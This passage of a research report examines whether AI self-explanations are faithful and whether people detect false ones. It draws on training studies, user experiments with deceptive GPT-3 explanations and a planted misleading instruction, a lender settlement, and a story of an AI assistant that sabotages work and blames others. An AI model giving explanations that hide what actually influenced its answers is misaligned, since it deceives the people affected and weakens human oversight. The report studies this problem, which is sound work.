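Developers can also train a model to give accurate explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) illustrates its method with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The explanation should mention the added word because it changed the answer, but should have left it out if the answer had stayed the same.

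In training, each model earned a reward whenever its explanation followed this rule. The researchers inserted random words for some models and added opinions for others, such as a teacher's belief that the answer was A. They scored each model by the correlation between what influenced its answers and what its explanations mentioned. A model scores 0 if it always mentions the inserted word or never does. A model that mentions 80 of 100 influential words and 20 of 100 words that had no influence scores 0.6.

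The two models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scored close to 0 before training. After training, they scored between 0.40 and 0.66 on test questions like those they had trained on, and up to 0.69 on new kinds of task. If a model's errors were evenly split, a score of 0.66 would still mean that it was wrong about one influence in six.

Training a model to disclose one kind of influence did not transfer well to other kinds. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.178 on opinions, and Qwen showed even less transfer. So a lender that trained its model to disclose the effect of an applicant's address could not assume the model would also disclose the effect of her age.

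Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but when they explained their answers in words, they still tended to omit or deny the word's influence. Models therefore seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it.

The trained models' explanations became shorter, especially when the models detected no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to name the wrong factor, but it can also be less informative. The researchers also warn that part of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers, because they recorded what influenced each model before training and did not update that record during training.

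### Why the tests disagree

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the lender's language model happens to make exactly the same decisions as the old formula. It refuses the applicant who has five years of credit history and a recent move, and explains that her history is two years too short.

- Kalyvas and colleagues' method would count this as accurate, because with seven years she would score 70 − 30 = 40 and pass.
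- Cheah and colleagues' method would count it as inaccurate if the researchers tested the move, because the move changed the answer and the explanation does not mention it.
- In Mayne and colleagues' test, it depends on the similar case. If that applicant has seven years of history and a recent move, the explanation helps the observer. If she has five years and no recent move, the observer will expect a refusal, but she scores 50 and passes.

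A hint test is narrower than any of these because it checks only whether the model mentions one planted influence. A model could mention that influence and still give a false account of everything else.

The laws differ in a similar way. US credit rules require the factors "actually considered or scored", so a test of whether the explanation mentions the real influences fits them best. The EU's highest court accepted that a counterfactual explanation might be enough under the GDPR, and this kind of explanation is closer to what Kalyvas and colleagues measured. A supplier that advertises "faithful" explanations should therefore have to state which test it used, since a good score on one test may be weak evidence of compliance with a particular law.

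Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the existing tests suit language models. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. It can also change its answer because of a missing comma, so a change after an edit doesn't prove that the edited fact mattered. When text has been altered, some models refuse to answer, while others still detect a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expressed one.

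These problems are serious for tests that insert or delete words, but they matter less for Mayne and colleagues' results, which come mostly from real records. When the researchers reworded their prompts for one model, its gain stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. They also ran two models repeatedly to see how much random variation limited the scores. Perfect predictions of Qwen 3 32B's usual answers would have given a gain of only 77.8%. Its explanations gave a gain of 35.6%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

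Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions, as well as by their accuracy. They do not treat helpfulness as a substitute for accuracy, and write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

### Longer explanations for some people than for others

Explanations can also be more informative for some groups than for others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 cases about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each case had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, often signalled by their name. The prompt stated the decision and asked the model to explain it. The models had not made these decisions, so they had no reasons of their own to report. The same is true of a language model that writes refusal letters for a separate scoring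 system.

The two explanations in a pair differed on average by about 30 words and two school grades in reading level. These differences are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than they seem, because Veldanda measured only their size, not which person got the longer text, and almost any two texts will differ somewhat. The study did not compare pairs of people from the same group, which would have shown how much variation to expect regardless of group.

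The results on direction are more useful but much less consistent. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men did. Muslims received fewer distinct reasons than Christians in 62% of pairs, though that result comes from only eight of the 80 cases. The differences by race and age were not statistically significant. In all, four of the 25 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

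Veldanda did not measure whether the explanations were correct, so the study can't show whether any group received more false ones. The difference in length between the two explanations in a pair varied widely by model, averaging 74 words for Qwen3 32B and about 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation. Instructing it to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail, did not significantly narrow the gap.

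## Do people notice when an AI explanation is wrong?

People usually don't notice when an AI explanation is wrong unless they have something to check it against. In most experiments, explanations didn't help people tell whether an AI system's advice was right. They either made people more willing to follow the advice or made no difference. In the few experiments where researchers deliberately gave people wrong explanations, the explanations misled them, especially those who knew little about the subject.

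### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment on people who were about to use a photocopier. A researcher asked each person to let her copy five pages first. 60% agreed when she gave no reason, and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she said it was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier.

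The empty reason worked only for this small favour. When the researcher had 20 pages, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty one and 42% with the real one. The groups averaged only 20 people. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that the content of a reason could matter even for small requests, because people agreed less often if the reason was something the person asking could control.

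In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a prototype program that gave nutrition advice. People reported similar trust whether the explanations were real or empty, but the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups and could easily have missed a difference. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, cite all three studies as evidence that even poor explanations can influence people. The photocopier results suggest that whether they do depends on what is at stake. A refused applicant has a lot to lose and will probably read her letter closely, while a loan officer who approves hundreds of automated recommendations a week has less reason to read each explanation.

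### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Suppose a loan officer at the invented lender sees the model's recommendation and an explanation, then makes the final decision. The model recommends refusing the applicant who has just moved, which is the right decision only if she would have defaulted. Of the two explanations below, only the one about her move is accurate.

| Advice to refuse her | Explanation | What the officer should do |
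|---|---|---|
| Right | "She moved within the last year" | Refuse her and give that reason |
| Right | "Her income is too low" | Refuse her, but correct the reason |
| Wrong | "She moved within the last year" | Approve her |
| Wrong | "Her income is too low" | Approve her |

An accurate explanation can help the officer catch wrong advice. If he knows that she only moved to a flat across the street, a 30-point deduction for moving looks foolish, and he may overrule it. The explanation about income is more plausible, so he has less reason to investigate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes wrong advice with a persuasive explanation as "perhaps even worse" than right advice with an unhelpful one.

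Most experiments vary only whether the AI's advice is right. The explanation supports whatever the AI recommends, and the researchers don't measure whether it reflects how the AI reached its answer. These experiments show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, but not whether people notice inaccurate explanations.

The wrong explanations used in experiments mostly contain errors about the world, such as the wrong colour for a bird. The lender's false explanation is wrong only about the model, which makes it harder to catch.

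### When the advice is wrong

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 12 of them, and half the participants also saw written explanations. Explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

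Explanations still improved the participants' decisions overall, because three-quarters of the advice was right:

- without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9% + 0.25 × 40.0% = 62.4% correct
- with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6% + 0.25 × 37.7% = 65.4% correct

If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only a quarter of the time, their accuracy would have fallen from 47.5% to 46.9%. A company could therefore truthfully report that explanations improved its staff's decisions, even if the explanations did not help anyone spot a mistake.

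*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people abandoned their own answer for the AI's. The analysis covered 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with AI advice that was right 73% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) had also found this partial ability, which explanations did not significantly change.

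The format of the explanation made a large difference in Spillner and colleagues' study, although every format showed which facts about the student had counted most:

| Explanation and reader | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

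Written explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost equally well whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers did not test these subgroup figures statistically, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall rates.

Spillner and colleagues also checked whether people were reading by hiding an instruction in one explanation that told them to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. It was on the easiest question, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. An officer who already agrees with a refusal would also have little reason to read the explanation, and could easily pass on a false one unread.

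*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that written explanations increased overreliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. In the experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the relevant words in the praise had no significant effect on overreliance.

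By contrast, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of explanations on overreliance. The 208 participants checked eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI verdict, which was right half the time, and chose whether to use it or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

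| Experiment | Followed wrong advice without an explanation | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the certainty | 35.5% | 32.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, trained tutors | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, other participants | 75.5% | 79.7% |

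The tasks in the table differ too much to show which explanations work best. Chen and colleagues' figures also overstate the AI's influence, because people who saw no advice gave the same wrong answers about half the time. But none of these written explanations significantly reduced overreliance.

In Warren and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of explanations probably reflected what they thought of the AI's verdict more than the quality of the explanation. Participants rated explanations as more useful when the AI was right, but so did the group without real explanations. That group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty score, and rated it 5.16 out of 7 when the verdict was right and 4.24 when it was wrong.

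Clinicians also seem to miss faults that an AI explanation reveals. In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers then showed them advice from models they had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with the biased advice alone, and by 9.1 points when the clinicians also saw images of which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The images sometimes highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bones, which could have exposed the bias, but the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

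Explanations may add little for experts, even when the AI's advice is useful. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

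### When researchers falsify the explanation

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 participants, both bird experts and non-experts, to identify birds from photographs, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI explained its advice with either text or a set of example images. The study varied the correctness of the explanation separately from that of the advice, so the AI could name the right species but describe features that the bird in the photograph did not have.

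*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds. In another study it describes, incorrect written explanations made people less accurate at classifying architectural styles, and left them worse at classifying buildings on their own afterwards. A false explanation can therefore do damage even when the advice is right, because the reader may learn the false reason and use it again.

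People may also explain away a flaw that they do notice. Chen and colleagues summarise earlier research in which most participants who saw right advice with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of immediately doubting the advice. This can lead to a good decision, but it would be a problem for a lender, which also has to give the applicant the real reason.

The largest of these experiments, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), asked 589 people to rate true and false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then told them, sometimes wrongly, whether each headline was true, and they could change their ratings. Half the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. The explanations were honest when the verdict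 was right and deceptive when it was wrong, so the experiment did not test a right verdict with a false explanation.

Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so the results don't show how persuasive a typical false explanation is.

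Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence than it seems that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, because ratings often have more room to move toward a false verdict than toward a true one. On a scale of 1 to 5, someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without explanations avoids this problem.

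The 2024 version of the study accidentally shows how easily false explanations can go unnoticed. Its table of examples labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. It labels the explanation that the box has a matte black coating as honest, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the two explanations' labels are reversed. The example comes from a separate set of trivia questions, so the error does not affect the main results.

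None of these experiments isolates the lender's problem of an explanation that is wrong about the model. Baer and colleagues came closest. They invented an AI that sorted graphs into two classes, so they knew which part of each graph determined the AI's answer. They showed 200 participants graphs with the supposedly relevant part highlighted in colour. The highlighting overlapped the part that determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

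People predicted the AI's answers less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. Accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small errors in an explanation may do little harm, but this study can't establish that. Even fully correct explanations helped only some participants predict much better than chance.

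Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI matched their ability to predict its answers only when the highlighting used to explain those answers was fully correct. A company that checks its explanations by asking customers whether they were clear may therefore get the least informative answers when the explanations are wrong. Some participants also predicted the AI's answers correctly but gave the wrong rule when asked how it worked.

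### Short tasks and real decisions

These experiments mostly involve paid volunteers making quick decisions about other people's problems. Mishra and colleagues' participants judged 16 cars in a median of 17 minutes for a fixed £2.50. Spillner and colleagues' participants took a median of 5.9 seconds to make a final decision. Someone whose own application was refused has far more reason to examine the explanation, so the experiments may underestimate how often applicants would find errors they had the means to check.

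The experiments may overestimate how often professionals notice mistakes. The advice was wrong about a quarter of the time in the used-car and student experiments and half the time in the fact-checking one. An officer whose system is wrong once in 50 cases has fewer chances to learn that it makes mistakes and less reason to look for them. The experiments also last minutes, so most can't show whether people become more careful after a false explanation misleads them.

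In some experiments, there was also no real AI reasoning for the explanations to describe. Spillner and colleagues, who tested highlighting, chose the AI's advice themselves and then worked backwards to decide which facts to highlight. Such experiments can show how people react to explanations, but not whether accurate explanations would have worked better than inaccurate ones.

### What helps people catch an error

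*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. This would explain many of the disappointing results. For example, a paragraph on why a used car is overpriced gives the reader an opinion but little they can check.

Warren and colleagues made checking unusually easy by putting the documents behind each verdict one click away in the same window. In their study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In an earlier study they cite, where the evidence was behind links, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

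Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence may have prevented explanations from increasing overreliance. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Explanations also seemed to reduce checking. Participants who received no real explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than those in the groups with explanations (55% and 57%).

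The bird experiment suggests that knowing the subject also helps, but people can reject wrong advice because they are sceptical rather than because they know more. In Chen and colleagues' study, trained tutors followed wrong advice less often than the other participants, but they also rejected more right advice and made fewer correct judgments overall. Without AI, they had been no better at the task than anyone else. People's opinion of their own knowledge is an even worse guide to whether they will notice a wrong explanation. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

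Contradictions can alert people to an error. According to Mishra and colleagues, an earlier study found that inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were less effective at making people believe false headlines when the reasons given did not support the verdict. But these signs are missing when a false explanation is logically sound, or when it is a single claim such as "Your income is too low".

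Mishra and colleagues tested whether people would use a visible conflict between an AI's verdicts. Some participants saw the overall advice along with two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. The researchers had chosen cars for which the overall advice was equally reliable whether or not the two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people reasonably decided much as they would have without seeing them. But when the verdicts agreed, people treated this as confirmation, even though it didn't make the advice more reliable. Overall, showing the separate verdicts reduced how often people rejected wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

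Information about an AI system's record can help people notice its errors more directly than an explanation of one decision. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports experiments on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, in which 225 participants took part and people were told how well an AI performed on particular kinds of case. These descriptions helped people identify the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. Similarly, a loan officer who knew that a model was often wrong about people who had just moved would know which refusals to examine, even if their explanations never mentioned the move.

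The timing and content of explanations also matter. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients with advice from an AI, with 20 to 30 people in each group. After every question, they rated their trust in the AI out of 10. People were less likely to reject right advice if they saw an argument for the AI's answer only when their trust was below 5. They were less likely to accept wrong advice if they saw reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8, and a forced ten-second pause had the same effect. Doctors' diagnoses became less accurate when they saw supporting explanations every time.

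The AI in these tests was a simulation that chose right or wrong answers at random, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations separately, so none of them could have accurately described how the AI reached its answer. They helped because they gave people something to think about before deciding.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes a similar benefit for people reading radiology reports. In some tasks, participants and the AI both gave wrong answers at first, but participants switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong answer. They had the radiology report in front of them, so they could check the explanation against it.

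Evidence and expertise can make a refused applicant more confident in a false explanation. If she is wrongly told that her income was the reason, she may believe it more when her payslips are consistent with it and a friend who works in banking agrees that it sounds right.

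## Do false explanations erode trust in AI?

False explanations probably erode trust once people find out about them, but there is little direct evidence. Experiments show that bad decisions reduce trust, and that people hold one AI system's failures against others. The effect is much less clear when the decision was sound and only the explanation was false.

### From a false letter to lost trust

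Suppose the invented lender tells the applicant "Your income is too low", when it really refused her because she had just moved. The argument that such letters erode trust has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The letter makes her trust the lender's model more than she should. To show this, researchers would have to compare people who receive a false explanation with people who receive none.
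2. She acts on the letter and loses by it, or contests the refusal on the wrong point. The evidence would come from real people who received wrong reasons.
3. She learns that the reason was false and loses trust in the model and the lender. Researchers would have to measure trust before and after people learn this, without also telling them that the decision was wrong.
4. She becomes suspicious of other AI systems and doubts even their accurate explanations. This requires the same measurements for a system that did nothing wrong.

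The last two steps depend on her finding out that the letter was false. If she never does, her trust stays high, so a lender that conceals its false explanations could score very well in a survey of customer trust.

### Trust that the system has not earned

Danry and colleagues' main experiment showed that deceptive explanations can make people believe an AI's wrong verdicts. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check an AI's answers. They gave high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The table shows the share of answers that each group of 25 people accepted. The last column is calculated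 from the accuracy rates that Palod and colleagues report.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' study is better evidence that one-sided explanations increase trust than that the extra trust is misplaced. They conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The results support this for right answers, where acceptance rose by 14 percentage points. For wrong answers it rose by only five, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was also highest in the group that saw no explanation.

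People may trust a false explanation less if they can compare it with an honest one. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) asked people to imagine a reporter writing a headline with a language model's help. When they ranked several responses, they reported less trust in those whose explanations deliberately misrepresented the model's reasoning. According to Palod and colleagues, people who saw the responses one at a time rated them as equally trustworthy. Refused applicants are in a similar position, since they normally get one letter and have no other explanation to compare it with.

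### Wrong reasons from a student-loan lender

A Massachusetts case shows how real applicants could receive wrong reasons. On 10 July 2025, the state Attorney General's Office reported a settlement with Earnest Operations, which used AI models to assess loan applications (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit to breaking any law.

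The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that the problem began with a drop-down menu from which employees had to choose one to three reasons when they turned someone down. Some versions of the menu omitted educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the type of degree and the school's rank and average loan default rate. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had rejected the applicant, without any insight into its decision.

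The letters could do harm even if nobody intended to deceive anyone. The office alleged that the school default rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. An applicant who was given some other reason would not have known that her school had counted against her, so she would have had less reason to suspect discrimination. The office also alleged that the inaccurate notices kept people from understanding their own creditworthiness.

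The document has no information about applicants after they were refused, so it can't show how many acted on a wrong reason or what they came to think of Earnest. The allegations also covered biased scoring, inconsistent decisions by staff and automatic refusals based on immigration status. Anyone who lost trust in Earnest after reading about the settlement could have been reacting to any of these.

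*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case behind the EU court's 2025 ruling on automated credit assessments, began after a phone company refused a customer a contract. Richard de la Tour (2024), an adviser to the court, recounts in his opinion that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed a particularly high credit rating, but according to the profile it had actually generated, she couldn't afford even €10 a month. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that the information was "contrary to the facts".

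She could see that something was wrong because a high rating doesn't fit with a refusal. She would not have had that clue if she had been told "Your income is too low." But spotting the contradiction did not quickly get her the real explanation. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, or good enough reasons for withholding it. The city authority that was supposed to enforce the ruling then refused, because it thought the company had already told her enough. More than five years after the 2019 ruling, the EU's highest court was still deciding what she was entitled to know.

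Most people have even less chance of discovering that a reason they were given is false. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that people in most EU countries can see their credit reports, but that the agencies have refused to disclose how they weigh the data.

### Should people trust the system at all?

NIST's 2020 draft assumed that people might trust a system less if it couldn't explain its answers. Several commenters objected that this treated trust as a good thing in itself.

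IEEE-USA (2020) wrote that the goal of explainability is to calibrate people's trust, or match it to the system's reliability. It called trust in untrustworthy systems "a source of failure" and advised designers to tell people when not to trust a system. By this standard, a fall in trust is sometimes an improvement. If the lender's model is poor and its false letters made it look sensible, applicants who become suspicious have corrected a mistake. They are harmed if they also come to distrust a good model or ignore an accurate explanation that could have helped them.

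Haga and Vickers, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, added that even an accurate explanation can lead people to trust a model too much. They were concerned about a surrogate model that closely matches the real model when the real model "aligns poorly with reality". Suppose moving house barely predicts whether people repay their loans. "You moved within the last year" is still an accurate explanation of the loan refusal, and a loan officer who reads such a definite rule may assume there is good evidence for it. An accurate explanation would therefore not be enough to calibrate his trust, because he would also need to know how often the model is right.

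The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a technology policy think tank, argued that a system's accuracy is likely to matter more to trust than its explanations. For example, people might prefer a weather forecasting system that is right nine times out of ten and explains nothing to one that is right seven times out of ten and gives its reasons. Hadjimichael, writing for the research organisation MITRE, similarly asked NIST for evidence that explainability leads to trust, since millions of people trust route planners that explain nothing.

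These examples are convincing for weather and traffic because people soon find out whether the system was right. A driver who keeps arriving late will stop using the route planner. A refused applicant can't judge the lender's model this way, because without the loan she never learns whether she would have repaid it. The lender's reason may be almost the only evidence she has about the model. Hadjimichael partly allowed for this difference by suggesting that some systems may not need explanations if errors have minor consequences and people have tested the model against real results.

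### The study behind the think tank's argument

The Center for Data Innovation relied on an experiment by Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They recruited 327 people and kept valid data from 286. Each person judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with a system's verdicts on display. The researchers varied how often the system was right. They also varied the explanation, which highlighted four words in a typical tweet. An accurate explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the system, while a false one highlighted words at random. Participants then filled in a 19-question survey about their trust, on which higher scores meant more trust:

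| How often the system was right | No explanation | Accurate explanation | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The think tank was right that the system's accuracy made the biggest difference. Every version of the 97% system scored higher than every version of the 76% system, and the 3% versions all scored lowest. Adding an explanation to the 97% system, whether accurate or random, reduced trust. In the 76% system, random explanations clearly reduced trust but accurate ones did not.

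The Center for Data Innovation drew a further conclusion that the results don't support. Because people distrusted the worst system whatever its explanations, the Center suggested that misleading people with false explanations may be difficult "for highly accurate systems". But the worst system was almost always wrong, and participants had just judged the same tweets themselves. With the highly accurate system, false explanations lowered trust no more than accurate ones did, so the trust scores provide no evidence that people recognized them as false.

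Random words are also easier to doubt than a typical false reason. Most people will find it odd if a system highlights "the" and "on" to explain why a tweet is offensive. A false reason for rejecting a loan, such as "Your income is too low," is more believable because it sounds like something a lender would say. Papenmeier and colleagues recommended that future research test whether people also accept explanations that look meaningful but misrepresent the model.

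People's behaviour did not always match the trust they reported. When the 97% system made a mistake on a tweet that people had judged correctly, they switched to its wrong answer 36% of the time if they saw accurate explanations, 17% if they saw random ones and 6% if they saw none. Yet the people who saw no explanations reported the most trust. The researchers warn that the behavioural results varied a lot, and this system made few mistakes for people to follow. Still, a company that surveyed its users could conclude that explanations had reduced their trust, even though the explanations had made them more likely to follow the system's errors.

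### Bad decisions or false reasons?

Papenmeier and colleagues don't describe telling anyone that the highlighting was random, so their study can't show how people react when they learn that an explanation was false. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) comes closer to showing this. Some of its participants saw a biased model that used each person's university, a fact that looks neutral. When the researchers revealed the bias and explained how the university was connected to it, people often felt less confident in the system, less safe relying on it and more wary of it. They also found it more predictable, so they seem to have understood it better while trusting it less.

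This is still not the effect of a false reason, because the model did use the university. An explanation that mentioned it was accurate but left out something important. Participants also learned that the model's decisions were biased, and they could reasonably have lost trust for that reason alone.

There is better evidence that bad decisions reduce trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an AI system's scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. People trusted the system less after inaccurate scores, which the researchers attributed to the scores violating people's expectations. They had preregistered a somewhat different hypothesis, so this one needs another test. If it is right, it may help explain why people accept plausible false reasons, since these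 match what they expect.

Explanations did not help people reject the inaccurate scores in this study. Those who saw explanations stayed closer to them than those who didn't.

An experiment could separate the two causes by telling people different things about the same refusal. Suppose four groups receive the letter about income and rate their trust in the lender out of 10. These invented averages show what the researchers might find:

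| What people learn about the refusal | Nothing about the reason | That the reason was false |
|---|---|---|
| It was right, because she would have defaulted | 7 | 5 |
| It was wrong, because she would have repaid | 4 | 3 |

Here, learning that the reason was false lowers the lender's score by two points if the refusal was right and by one point if it was wrong. Learning that the refusal was wrong lowers the score by two or three points. Someone who compared only the 7 with the 3 would see a four-point fall and might attribute all of it to the false reason.

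The experiments above provide evidence about the left-hand column but not the right-hand one. Real scandals don't provide the missing evidence, because people usually hear about bad decisions and false reasons together, as with Earnest. The missing figures also matter to companies, because if false reasons reduce trust only slightly when the decisions are sound, a lender with a good model has little commercial reason to correct the false reasons in its letters, even after someone exposes them.

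### How distrust spreads

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether one system's failure affects how people see others. In 13 studies, 3,724 participants learned about failures in government services such as unemployment and disability benefits. They generalized an algorithm's failure to another algorithm more readily than a person's failure to another person. The researchers think this is because people see AI systems as much more alike than humans. They note that this is often a mistake, because government agencies use systems from many suppliers.

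If people react to false reasons in the same way, false explanations in one lender's letters could damage trust in a competitor that explains its decisions accurately. But the failures in these studies were errors and bias in decisions, so they don't show that this happens.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports experiments using a story about a false excuse, in which an assistant deliberately installs malicious software at work so that it can blame the damage for its own delays. In one experiment with 684 people, participants thought worse of the morals of AIs in general after reading that the assistant was an AI, but did not think worse of humans in general after reading that it was human. In an earlier experiment, which asked only about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group, the effect was similar for both. The experiments measured moral judgments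 rather than trust, and the assistant had also sabotaged its colleagues' work, which would anger people even if it had admitted everything.

None of these studies measured whether people who discovered one false explanation went on to doubt accurate ones. The claim that they do has the least evidence of any part of the argument, though it is the most worrying part for anyone who wants explanations to be useful.

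### Why lost trust may be hard to see

A survey could help if it asked people whether they had received a reason for an automated decision, whether they later found out that the reason was false, and how their trust changed. No public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask all three questions. General questions about trust in AI are a poor substitute, because people who believe a false explanation have no reason to report low trust, and those who do report it may be thinking about job losses.

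Usage figures can also be a misleading measure of trust. Alt (2020), of the Ethical AI Consortium, reminded NIST that people often have no choice about whether someone uses AI on them. A system can therefore lose people's trust without losing users. An applicant who no longer believes anything her lender's model produces may still apply, because she needs the money and the other lenders use models too.

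Some people will stop applying for benefits, though. Longoni and colleagues point out that people usually can't choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their claim, but they can decide not to claim. They found that news of an algorithm's failure can make people less willing to apply for public services. People who don't apply receive no refusal or explanation, so an agency that looked only at complaints about its letters would miss them.

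## How could a rule demand correct explanations, and who would check them?

A rule could demand correct explanations by stating what an explanation must get right, specifying a test for it, and giving someone outside the company enough access to run that test. All three are difficult. Published accuracy tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation, and people who see only a company's decisions and explanations usually can't run the tests.

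### Three tests of accuracy

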